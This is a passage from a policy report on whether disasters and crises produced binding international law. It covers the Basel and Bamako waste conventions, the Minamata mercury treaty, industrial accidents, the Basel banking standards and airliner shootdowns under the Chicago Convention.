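The scandals did change who took part in the negotiations and what they argued about. Kummer Peiry reports in *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* that the number of states at the sessions rose from 24 to almost 80. In May 1988 African ministers condemned waste imports as "a crime against Africa and the African people", and African governments demanded a complete ban on the trade. Attention shifted to exports from rich to poor countries, even though the great majority of international shipments were between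 industrialised countries.

This also made agreement harder. A meeting of African and Western ministers in Dakar in January 1989 ended in open disagreement, and the next negotiating session settled only a few provisions. UNEP's director rescued the draft through informal talks in early March, less than three weeks before the final conference.

African states proposed more than twenty changes at the last session, and Myslicki lists three results. First, the treaty covers household waste and the ash from burning it, the kind of cargo the *Khian Sea* had carried. Second, a waste also counts as hazardous if the exporting, importing or transit country's own law defines it that way. Third, the parties had to consider a full or partial ban three years after the treaty took effect. Industrialised countries refused to include an immediate ban.

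On 22 March 1989, 116 states adopted the Basel Convention unanimously. African states thought it too weak, so none of them signed it that day. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan also put off signing, because they thought it too strict.

### How prior consent works

The Basel Convention allows most shipments of hazardous waste if every country involved has agreed to them beforehand. The Basel Convention's *Controlling transboundary movements of hazardous wastes* divides the procedure into four stages:

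1. The exporter informs its own government of the planned shipment, and that government notifies the importing country and any country the waste will pass through.
2. The importing country replies in writing. It can agree, attach conditions, refuse or ask for more information. It must also confirm that the exporter and the disposer have a contract for sound treatment of the waste. Transit countries must agree in writing too, unless they have waived that requirement, in which case 60 days without a reply is enough.
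3. The exporting country issues a document that travels with the waste, and each person who takes charge of the shipment signs it.
4. The disposer confirms that it has dealt with the waste as the contract required. If no confirmation arrives, the exporting country has to follow up.

If the exporter broke the rules, or nobody can complete the shipment as agreed, the exporting country must normally ensure that the waste comes back or goes somewhere safe. Parties may not send hazardous waste to a party that has banned it, or to a country outside the treaty unless a separate agreement offers comparable protection.

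The procedure is weak because it starts only when somebody declares the waste. The United States had used a similar system since 1984, and Handley cites estimates that its actual exports were up to eight times the reported amount, not counting smuggling. An Environmental Protection Agency official told him that many exporters did not bother to give notice because nobody enforced the rule.

The Basel Convention took effect in May 1992. *Country Status*, a tally by the campaign group Basel Action Network, listed 191 parties in April 2026. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it.

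### Africa's own treaty

African states adopted the Bamako Convention on 30 January 1991, less than two years after the conference in Basel, and it took effect in April 1998. It bans all imports of hazardous waste into Africa, including radioactive waste, which the Basel Convention leaves out. It also defines hazardous waste more widely. Kuepouo explains in *Why Africa's Own Treaty May Be the Key* that waste counts as hazardous under Bamako if it contains a listed substance or has a dangerous property, whereas the Basel Convention requires both.

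The Bamako Convention has had little administrative support. Its parties first met in June 2013, fifteen years after it took effect, according to IISD (2013). Kuepouo counts 29 parties and says the convention still does not function as intended. Nigeria, where officials found the Koko drums, is not a party, and neither are Ghana and Kenya, two other regular targets for dumping.

UNEP cites Koko as one reason for the Bamako Convention. It also cites the *Probo Koala* case, which happened fifteen years after states adopted the treaty and so cannot have influenced it.

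### The export ban, 1995 to 2019

Developing countries kept pressing for the ban they had failed to get in Basel. In March 1994 the parties decided by consensus that OECD countries should stop exporting hazardous waste to all other countries. Opponents said such a decision could not be binding, so in September 1995 the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment. The ban covers waste sent for recycling as well as for disposal. Recycling was more contentious because the materials have commercial value.

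The amendment needed ratification by three quarters of the parties, but governments disagreed about whether to count only the 87 parties at the time of adoption or also the states that joined the convention later. The first method would require 66 ratifications, and the second well over a hundred. Indonesia and Switzerland led an effort to break the deadlock, and in 2011 the parties settled on 66.

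Only ratifications by the original 87 parties counted towards the 66 required. Croatia provided the last one needed, and the ban took effect on 5 December 2019, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019). This took 24 years, though the European Union and many other parties had already applied similar bans at home. By April 2026, 104 parties had ratified. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea had not, so the ban does not bind them.

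Changes to the Basel Convention's technical lists are much faster because parties have six months to opt out, under a rule like the one in the International Health Regulations. The parties agreed in June 2022 to bring all electronic waste under the consent procedure, and the change took effect in January 2025, according to the convention's *E-waste Amendments*.

### Minamata and the 57-year delay

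For decades the Chisso chemical company discharged mercury from its factory into Minamata Bay. The mercury built up in fish and shellfish, and people who ate them suffered nerve damage. Some babies were born severely disabled because their mothers had eaten contaminated fish. Japan has recognised more than 2,200 victims there. In 1959 a company doctor produced the disease in a cat by feeding it factory waste, but Chisso kept the result secret. The Japanese government did not officially name the factory as the cause until 1968, a few months after Chisso had stopped using the process that produced the mercury waste.

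Other governments saw this as a Japanese problem for Japan to solve. In 1972 states agreed to a convention on waste at sea that banned ships from dumping mercury, but it did not cover discharges from factory pipes.

Research later showed that mercury pollution was international. Coal-fired power stations and small gold mines release mercury vapour, which can cross oceans before it settles and enters the food chain. In the Faroe Islands, far from any large source, researchers found in the 1990s that children whose mothers had eaten more contaminated whale meat did slightly worse on tests of memory and attention. UNEP's first global mercury assessment, published in 2002, brought such findings together, and the next year its Governing Council accepted that the findings justified international action.

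The United States then insisted on voluntary partnerships. In February 2009, a month after President Obama took office, his administration reversed course and supported a binding treaty. China and India dropped their objections, and the Governing Council ordered negotiations that month. The change was less abrupt in domestic policy, since Congress had already voted in 2008 to ban American exports of mercury.

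States adopted the Minamata Convention in October 2013. EnviroNews Nigeria reported the fiftieth ratification on 18 May 2017, and the convention took effect ninety days later. It bans new mercury mines and gives existing ones fifteen years to close. It phases out many mercury products, such as certain batteries and lamps, and requires the importing country's written consent for trade in mercury. New coal-fired power stations must use the best available techniques to control emissions, while governments can choose among several weaker measures for existing ones. Small-scale gold mining, the largest source of mercury emissions, remains legal, but countries with a significant amount of it must write a national plan and take steps to reduce mercury use.

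The convention also banned, from 2018, the process that had poisoned Minamata Bay, fifty years after Chisso gave it up.

The ten-year rule excludes the Minamata Convention, which could be seen as unfair to treaties that depend on slow science. Minamata disease gave doctors some of their best evidence of how mercury harms unborn children, and that evidence helped make the case for the treaty. The Japanese government's long delay in admitting the cause could also justify counting from 1968, but that would still leave a gap of 45 years.

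Excluding Minamata is fair for the claim being tested here. Governments had known about the disaster for half a century without negotiating a mercury treaty. The 2013 treaty followed changes over the previous decade in the evidence of worldwide pollution and in the American position. Using a window long enough to include Minamata would also mean crediting many other old disasters with treaties that had more recent causes.

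### Bhopal and the European accidents

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 was by far the deadliest event on this list. On the night of 2 December, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the city and spread through the crowded neighbourhoods around it. The state government later put immediate deaths at 3,787, and other estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000.

The gas from the Bhopal plant stayed inside India, so no neighbouring government had a reason to demand a treaty. The disaster's international element was the plant's ownership, since Union Carbide, an American company, held just over half of the Indian subsidiary. A New York court nevertheless sent the victims' claims back to India, where the government settled for $470 million in 1989. A treaty could have made parent companies answerable for plants abroad, but the cost would have fallen on companies based in the countries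 with the most influence over such a treaty. The United Nations began negotiating a code of conduct for multinational companies in the 1970s and gave up in 1992.

Most of the worldwide response to chemical accidents was voluntary, such as a 1988 UNEP programme to help towns near chemical plants prepare for them. The exception is a 1993 International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on major industrial accidents. The ILO links the convention to Bhopal, but few states have joined it.

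The Bhopal disaster led more directly to law in Europe. The European Community had already adopted a directive in 1982, after the Seveso accident, requiring operators of dangerous plants to assess the risks, report them to the authorities and tell people living nearby what to do in an accident. In 1987, citing Bhopal, the Community lowered the quantities at which the rules applied to several toxic substances, including methyl isocyanate.

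On 1 November 1986, a fire broke out at Sandoz's warehouse near Basel. Water from the firefighters' hoses carried tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine, turning it red and killing its eels for hundreds of kilometres downstream. The European Community responded in 1988 by extending its directive on industrial accidents to more storage sites. The directive did not bind Switzerland, which was outside the Community but belonged to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. In 1992 the Commission's members adopted a convention requiring states to prevent industrial accidents whose effects could cross borders, prepare for them with their neighbours and give warning when one happens. It took effect in 2000, and Switzerland is a party.

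A dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare broke in January 2000 and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide, which killed fish in Hungary and flowed into the Danube. The European Union extended its accident rules to more mining operations in 2003 and adopted a directive on mining waste in 2006. Countries in the wider region also wrote a protocol on compensation in Kyiv in 2003, but it never took effect. UNEP and the mining industry produced a voluntary worldwide code for companies that handle cyanide.

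### *Probo Koala*: a scandal with the treaty already in force

In August 2006 the tanker *Probo Koala* unloaded toxic waste in Abidjan, and a local contractor dumped it at open sites around the city. Chasek reports that at least 15 people died and more than 100,000 sought medical treatment.

The Basel Convention had been in force for fourteen years when the *Probo Koala*'s waste was dumped in Abidjan, but whether it covered the waste was open to dispute. The convention excludes waste from a ship's normal operations if another treaty covers it, and this waste came from cleaning a cheap petroleum product with caustic soda on board. The parties later adopted a new strategic framework and more guidance, but no new duties. In 2012 IMO amended the SOLAS convention to prohibit production processes on ships at sea, which closed part of the gap. If a committee paper gives Abidjan as a reason for the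 amendment, the *Probo Koala* would count as a case that produced binding rules.

### Outcome classes

| Event | Worldwide outcome | Regional outcome | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minamata disease, 1956 | No specific result within ten years | None | (Minamata Convention, 2013) |
| Seveso, 1976 | No specific result | Binding directive | European directive, 1982 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | New treaty in force, few parties | Binding amendment | ILO convention, 1993; European amendment, 1987 |
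| Sandoz, 1986 | No specific result | New treaty in force | Industrial accidents convention, 1992 |
| Koko and *Khian Sea*, 1986–88 | New treaty in force | New treaty in force | Basel Convention, 1989; Bamako Convention, 1991 |
| Baia Mare, 2000 | No specific result | Binding directives | European directives, 2003 and 2006 |
| *Probo Koala*, 2006 | Soft law only | None | Basel strategic framework, 2011 |

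Two of the seven entries led to worldwide binding law and five to binding regional law. Bhopal counts as worldwide only because of the ILO convention.

Koko and the *Khian Sea* share an entry because the evidence for each is incomplete. Myslicki, who took part in the Basel talks, gives the *Khian Sea*'s voyage as an example of why many countries wanted controls. The conference's resolutions, printed in UNEP's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989), cite the African ministers' protest of May 1988 but don't name Koko. If the two were treated separately, the *Khian Sea* would clearly qualify for the Basel Convention and Koko for the Bamako Convention.

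## Financial crises and their voluntary standards

Since 1974, central banks and regulators have responded to most international banking crises by writing new standards, almost none of which legally bind a state. Many banks follow them because national regulators have copied them into their own rules.

The six crises used here are the failure of the German bank Herstatt (1974), the Latin American debt crisis (1982), the Asian crisis (1997–98), the global crisis of 2007–09, the euro crisis (2010–12) and the bank failures of March 2023. The choice is a judgement. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have catalogued about 150 banking crises since 1970, but most stayed largely within one country. Herstatt is included because it exposed a danger to banks abroad, though it would not qualify on losses alone.

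### Herstatt and the unfinished trade

Herstatt had lost heavily by betting on exchange rates. On 26 June 1974 German authorities closed it at the end of the banking day, when it was still morning in New York.

Suppose another bank had agreed to buy $10 million from Herstatt for 25 million marks. It paid the marks in Frankfurt during German hours and expected the dollars in New York later that day, but the authorities closed Herstatt in between. The other bank could then lose the whole $10 million, less whatever the liquidators eventually paid back. If Herstatt had failed a day earlier, the bank would still have had its marks and could have bought the dollars elsewhere, paying only about $100,000 more even if the dollar had risen by 1%. *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007) traces the term "Herstatt risk" to missing dollar payments like this one.

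At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the G10 group of rich industrial countries set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, one early aim was to ensure that no bank escaped supervision. The committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign offices between home and host country authorities. It set out principles for supervisors but created no legal duties between states.

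The Concordat did not fix the timing problem that had harmed Herstatt's trading partners. Large banks dealt with it in 2002 by opening CLS, a jointly owned company that pays out each side's currency only if both sides have paid in.

### Basel I and the 8% ratio

In August 1982 Mexico told its creditors that it could not repay its debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their capital. A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

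Congress told American regulators in 1983 to make banks hold more capital. The banks complained that foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, could undercut them by holding less. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint capital standard, which raised the prospect that foreign banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The United States had made a similar threat over oil tankers. The Basel Committee published its own draft that December, and the G10 governors approved the Basel Capital Accord, or Basel I, in July 1988.

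Basel I asked banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Each type of asset had a weight, so safer assets required less capital. An invented bank with $1 billion of assets shows how this worked:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich countries' governments | $340 million | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to banks in rich countries | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
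| Home mortgages | $160 million | 50% | $80 million |
| Loans to businesses | $400 million | 100% | $400 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $500 million |

The bank needed 8% of $500 million, or $40 million. With only $35 million its ratio would be 7%, so it would have to raise $5 million or take less risk. It could, for example, replace $62.5 million of business loans with government bonds, which would cut its risk-weighted assets to $437.5 million and bring the ratio up to 8%.

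The BIS reports that virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced the Basel Accord's minimum capital ratio, including many that had no part in writing it. The accord did not oblige any of them to do so, but the European Community made the ratio binding on its members through a directive in 1989.

### From the Asian crisis to Basel III

In July 1997 Thailand ran short of the dollars it needed to defend its currency, and panic spread to Indonesia, South Korea and other countries. In 1999 the Group of Seven, the largest rich democracies, created the Financial Stability Forum, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators could compare risks. The Group of Twenty (G20), which includes large emerging economies, began the same year as a meeting of finance ministers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) traces both bodies to the Asian crisis. No treaty created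 either one, and the forum contributed to rules mainly by promoting twelve sets of existing standards.

Basel II, published in 2004, was not a response to a particular crisis. It let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Many of them entered the crisis of 2007–09 with too little capital and cash.

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has more members and a charter. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) notes that, under this charter, the board's decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

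The Basel Committee published Basel III in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman's failure. Before the crisis, a bank could meet the 8% capital rule while holding common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to only 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Basel III raised this minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, which a bank may use in bad times if it limits dividends and bonuses. At the weights in the table, the invented bank would need $35 million of common equity instead of $10 million. Basel III also set a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, regardless of risk, and a minimum stock of cash and easily sold assets, enough for a bank to survive 30 days of stress. A final package in 2017 limited how far banks could use their own models to reduce their capital requirements.

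None of the Basel standards binds a state. Under BIS's *Basel Committee Charter* (2018), the committee's decisions "do not have legal force". Members commit to putting the standards into domestic rules by set deadlines, but the charter provides no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Why central banks and finance ministries chose soft law

The Basel Committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors, many of which can already write rules for banks under national law. Those members can therefore agree on a standard in Basel and apply it at home without asking a parliament to ratify it.

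Voluntary standards can take effect much sooner than treaty amendments. In December 2010, the month the Basel Committee published Basel III, the IMF's governors approved an amendment to the fund's 1944 founding treaty that changed how members choose its executive board. The amendment took effect only in January 2016, largely because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. By then, the United States and the European Union had been applying the main Basel III capital rules for two years.

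Banks also change their practices faster than states can amend treaties. The Basel Committee revised the 1988 accord three times by 1996 and was still making adjustments in October 2026, when it finished measures against "window-dressing" by the largest banks (BIS's *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026)). Banks window-dress by shrinking on reporting dates to look less important to the financial system and so avoid extra capital requirements.

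*The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes the committee's approach as an indirect way to harmonise banking law through guidelines agreed by consensus. Peer and market pressure partly make up for the lack of legal duties. A bank below the usual minimum may have to pay more to borrow, and a foreign regulator may refuse to let it open a branch. G20 statements also mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, according to the FSB.

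Less admirably, soft law appealed to regulators and finance ministries because they could still relax the rules when their own banks complained.

### How well countries complied

Since 2012, the Basel Committee has checked whether its members adopt each standard on time and whether their rules match it. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed how every member had applied the risk-based capital rules, and BIS says many corrected their rules during the reviews. In December 2014 the committee rated the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because of its lighter treatment of loans to small businesses, which the European Union kept.

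Members have now adopted most of the 2010 package, and compliance is strong overall, according to the assessments, but many countries finished well after the deadlines. Compliance with the 2017 package, which was due by January 2023, has been worse. By September 2025 neither the United States nor Britain had applied it, although Britain had promised to start in January 2027. Britain and the European Union had written the rules on trading risk but postponed them, saying they wanted to see what the United States would do. The FSB suggests that countries may have applied the earlier recommendations more fully because the crisis was still recent.

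American regulators proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banks. After heavy opposition from banks, the Federal Reserve outlined a version in 2024 with a 9% increase for the largest banks. In March 2026 the regulators dropped the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Bautzer and Wilkes, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026), noted that the proposals had no deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get money to prepare. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finish shortly, but it gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

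### Whether voluntary standards were enough

Chatham House, which looks to past crises for lessons about AI, counts the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success and gives much of the credit to institutions that already existed, though it acknowledges that others dispute this. There is a good case for its view. Large banks' ratios of common equity to risk-weighted assets roughly doubled between 2011 and the early 2020s. The capital standards are expensive to meet, and they become binding on a bank once its national regulator adopts them. By contrast, the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents bind states but do not require them to make reactors safer.

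Critics can reply that a government breaks no law by changing its mind. The American delay gave other governments a reason to wait, since their banks did not want to face stricter rules than their American competitors faced. Poorer countries also had little say in the standards, even though the crisis hurt them too.

The bank failures of March 2023 gave both sides some evidence. Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. The FSB argues that existing reforms prevented a worse crisis. But it also counts the rarity of emergency government intervention as a key sign of success, and in 2023 the American and Swiss authorities both intervened on a large scale. The United States had exempted banks like Silicon Valley Bank from the 30-day rule, which the committee wrote for internationally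 active banks. But Credit Suisse had reported capital and liquidity well above the minimums, so a legal duty to follow the standards would not have saved it.

A treaty might not have prevented the American delay either. The United States has stayed out of the oil-spill liability conventions and the Basel Convention on waste, and a strict banking treaty would have needed approval from the same Senate. Voluntary standards were probably the strongest worldwide result available after 2008, and on bank capital they achieved more than many treaties do. Their weakness is that support for them fades as people forget the crisis, while the last and most contested rules are still waiting for approval.

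### When governments had to pool money

Governments did write binding agreements when they needed to lend to one another. In 2010 investors stopped lending to Greece at affordable rates, and soon Ireland and Portugal needed rescuing too. The euro countries first set up a temporary fund as a company under Luxembourg law. In February 2012 all seventeen signed a treaty creating a permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which could lend up to €500 billion. The treaty took effect that September.

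In March 2012, 25 of the European Union's 27 members signed a second treaty, known as the Fiscal Compact after its main part. It requires states to write strict limits on budget deficits into national law, and the European Court of Justice can fine a state that ignores a ruling to do so. Britain had blocked a change to the Union's own treaties, so the others wrote a separate one that only twelve euro countries needed to ratify. It took effect in January 2013.

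Voluntary promises would not have been much use for the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). A rescue fund can calm investors only if they believe every member will pay its share in the next crisis, and parliaments had to approve commitments of that size. Germany and other creditors also wanted something in return, so from March 2013 the ESM could make new loans only to countries that had ratified the Fiscal Compact. Countries that might need a rescue had little power to refuse. Capital standards are different because each country can apply them to its own banks and gain some protection even if others do not.

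Binding law was also harder to revise. In 2021 the euro countries signed an amendment that would let the ESM support the fund for closing failed banks. Every member had to ratify it, and Italy's parliament voted it down in December 2023.

Asian governments made a weaker bargain of the same kind. Many of them had resented the conditions attached to IMF loans in 1997–98. In May 2000 the finance ministers of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea met in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and agreed to build a network of currency swaps. In a swap, one central bank lends another dollars in exchange for its currency, and they reverse the trade later. These contracts create legal duties between public authorities, so they count here as binding, although central banks signed many of them and parliaments did not ratify them. Most of the money was available only to a country that also had an IMF programme.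 When South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it turned to the Federal Reserve instead. The governments replaced the network with a single $120 billion agreement in 2010, after the ten-year window had closed.

### Outcome classes

| Crisis | Worldwide outcome | Regional outcome | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herstatt, 1974 | Soft law only | None | Concordat, 1975 |
| Latin American debt, 1982 | Soft law only | None | Basel I, 1988 |
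| Asian crisis, 1997–98 | Soft law only | New binding agreements | Financial Stability Forum's standards; Chiang Mai swaps, from 2001 |
| Global crisis, 2007–09 | Soft law only | Binding regulation | Basel III, 2010; European Union capital regulation, 2013 |
| Euro crisis, 2010–12 | No specific result | New treaties in force | ESM treaty and Fiscal Compact, 2012 |
| Bank failures, March 2023 | No specific result so far | None so far | None |

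None of the six crises led to worldwide binding law, but three led to binding regional law. The euro crisis prompted the Basel Committee to reconsider the zero risk weight that many regulators give their own governments' bonds, but in 2017 it reported that its members could not agree on a change.

Two amendments to the IMF's treaty could change the worldwide result. The 1990 amendment lets the IMF suspend the voting rights of members that fail to meet their obligations to it, and the 2010 amendment changed its board. Neither regulates banks, and both dealt with long-running disputes inside the IMF. If the negotiating papers show that the debt crisis or the 2008 crash was a reason for either amendment, that crisis would move up to the binding-amendment class.

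## Airliners shot down, satellites destroyed and major cyberattacks

Armed forces or intelligence services caused most of the deadliest airliner shootdowns, the worst satellite break-ups and the best-known cyberattacks, whereas most of the disasters described so far were accidents or outbreaks. A government responsible for such an event has good reason to deny it, and usually belongs to the bodies where other states would negotiate a rule against such acts.

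At least five shootdowns have killed 100 or more people:

- Libyan Arab Airlines flight 114, which Israeli fighters brought down over Sinai in February 1973 (108 deaths)
- Korean Air Lines flight 007 (KAL 007), which a Soviet fighter brought down near the island of Sakhalin in September 1983 (269)
- Iran Air flight 655, which an American cruiser hit over the Persian Gulf in July 1988 (290)
- Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Russian-made missile hit over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 (298)
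- Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit near Tehran in January 2020 (176)

The list leaves out a November 1983 airliner crash that killed 130 people. Rebels in Angola claimed to have shot the plane down, but the government blamed a technical fault.

### KAL 007 and Article 3 bis

In 1973, Israeli fighters shot down Libyan Arab Airlines Flight 114 after it lost its way in bad weather and flew over territory that Israel occupied. At the time, the Chicago Convention of 1944 required states only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they made rules for their military ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that works under the convention, condemned the shootdown. Israel paid the victims' families, but states did not amend the convention in response.

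States amended the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The airliner had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course on its way from Alaska to Seoul and crossed Soviet territory twice before the fighter fired on it. The Soviet government first denied knowing what had happened, then said the flight had been spying for the United States. It vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on the shootdown, secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them hidden. The Russian government handed them over nine years later.

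No state has a veto in ICAO. France proposed an amendment within weeks, and on 10 May 1984, eight months after the shootdown, a special session of ICAO's Assembly unanimously adopted Article 3 bis. The parties "recognize" that states must not use weapons against airliners and other civil aircraft in flight. A fighter that intercepts an airliner must not endanger the people on board. The article does not alter states' rights under the UN Charter, which include self-defence.

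The rest of the article helps explain why the Soviet Union voted for it. A country may order an aircraft to land if it enters the country's airspace without permission, and every country must make its own airlines obey such orders. Each country must also forbid the deliberate use of its civil aircraft for purposes inconsistent with the convention, which a Soviet diplomat could present as a rule against spying. Western governments could say that the word "recognize" meant the ban on weapons already existed. The article doesn't mention KAL 007.

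The amendment needed 102 ratifications and took effect on 1 October 1998, more than fourteen years after its adoption. Few parliaments probably saw a need to hurry, since most governments thought that shooting at airliners was already illegal. ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists 164 parties to Article 3 bis, while its *Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists 193 parties to the convention itself. The article therefore does not bind 29 of ICAO's members as treaty law.

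### Iran Air 655: money but no new rule

The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it mistook a climbing Airbus for an attacking fighter and shot it down. States had adopted Article 3 bis four years earlier, but too few had ratified it for it to take effect. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, expressed distress and did not assign blame. ICAO's investigators recommended closer contact between warships and air traffic controllers, and in 1990 ICAO published a voluntary manual on military activities that endanger civil aircraft.

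In 1989, Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of Iranian victims, but did not accept legal responsibility.

This report does not count the settlement as a binding result, because it closed an old dispute and set no rule for later flights. The settlement did create legal duties between two states, name the event and come within ten years of it. But if such settlements counted, any disaster for which a government paid compensation would be treated as a source of law.

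### MH17: a veto, a manual and a ruling

MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet over the war in eastern Ukraine when it was shot down. Ukraine had closed the airspace there only below 32,000 feet, and about 160 airliners crossed the area that day. An international investigation team later traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade, but Russia denied any involvement.

In July 2015 Malaysia asked the Security Council to set up a criminal tribunal over the downing of Flight MH17. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the proposal. A Dutch court instead tried four suspects in their absence and convicted three of them in 2022. Russia has not extradited them, according to AFP's *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025).

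ICAO responded to the safety problem mainly with guidance, including a 2018 manual on how governments and airlines should assess the risks of flying near a war. Each state still decides whether to close its own airspace. A state may lose overflight fees if it does, and it may not want to admit that it has lost control of part of its territory. In December 2024, 38 people died when an Azerbaijani airliner crashed. By most accounts, Russian air defences had hit it as it approached the Russian city of Grozny.

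Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention gave the victims' governments a legal claim over the downing of Flight MH17. Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the ICAO Council in March 2022, according to the American Society of International Law. The Council, a group of elected member states, can rule on disputes under the Convention, and a state has no vote in its own case. It found against Russia on 12 May 2025. Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* describes this as the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states.

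Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025, contesting the decision "on all grounds", AP (2025) reported. Its main legal argument rests on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, under which the treaty does not affect states' "freedom of action" in case of war. The Council had reasoned that a state does not breach Article 3 bis if it uses force in accordance with the UN Charter or fights within the laws of war.

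In *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) argues that a state cannot use a war it began by aggression to escape its duties, because it would then profit from its own wrongdoing. He concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17. The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's 2022 invasion as aggression, but no equally authoritative finding covers the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014. If the court accepts Russia's reading of Article 89, Article 3 bis will offer airliners the least protection during wars, when the danger from missiles is greatest.

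The appeal suspends the Council's decision. The Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokeswoman said in November 2026 that the case had reached the merits and that Russia had raised nine objections. A state that loses its appeal and defies the ruling can lose its vote in ICAO. Russia has already lost influence there. The Ukrainian agency УНН's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026) reports that Russia did not stand for election to the Council later that November, after Ukraine, the United States and European countries took a joint position.

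### PS752 and the state that investigates itself

Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours before PS752 took off, but it left Tehran's airspace open. For three days the government denied that a missile had hit the airliner. It then admitted that the Revolutionary Guards had fired by mistake, and blamed a misaligned radar and an operator's error, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Asked to Open Case Against Iran over Downing of Flight*. On the sixth anniversary, Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) complained in its statement *Flight PS752* that Iran still refused to take full legal responsibility.

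Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain sued Iran at the ICJ in 2023 under a 1971 convention on attacks against aircraft, and brought a claim to the ICAO Council in January 2024. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction on 17 March 2025, according to the UK Government's *PS752* (2025), and Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later. The appeal paused the ICAO case, and the four states filed their reply with the court on 27 March 2026, Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported. Iran had itself relied on the Chicago Convention in its 1989 case over flight 655.

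Canada led a campaign for safer flight routes near conflicts, which produced voluntary commitments and a revised edition of ICAO's manual in 2023. Under ICAO's rules, the state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, so Iran investigated its own forces' shootdown of PS752. PS752 Justice, the victims' association, says it played a significant role in a binding amendment on such conflicts of interest, which is due to take effect on 23 November 2028. If ICAO's papers confirm that the shootdown led to the amendment, and the amendment takes effect, PS752 will be reclassified as a case that produced a binding amendment.

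### Lockerbie and the marking of explosives

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The bomb contained plastic explosive, which airport equipment at the time could rarely detect. In March 1991 states adopted a convention that requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives. Parties must ban the production and trade of unmarked explosives and use up or destroy most existing stocks, within three years for civilian stocks and fifteen for military ones. The convention took effect in June 1998, after 35 states had joined, including at least five that produced plastic explosives.

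A court later convicted a Libyan intelligence agent of the bombing, but American and Scottish prosecutors did not charge any Libyans until November 1991, eight months after states adopted the convention. So no government had to defend itself during the talks. The duties also fell mainly on a few factories. Czechoslovakia, which made the explosive Semtex, worked with Britain to promote the idea.

Lockerbie is included only for comparison, because it was a bombing rather than a shootdown. The 1985 bombing of Air India flight 182 killed 329 people, more than Lockerbie, and led to tighter airport security but no treaty of its own.

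### Satellite break-ups

Debris in orbit travels so fast that even a small piece can disable a working satellite. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025) counts 282 satellite break-ups, of which 214 were accidental explosions. Only three have clearly left more than 1,000 fragments large enough to track. *List of space debris producing events* gives these figures:

- In January 2007 China destroyed its old weather satellite Fengyun-1C with a missile, leaving 3,549 pieces.
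- In February 2009 the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided with Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite. The Russian satellite alone left 1,716 pieces.
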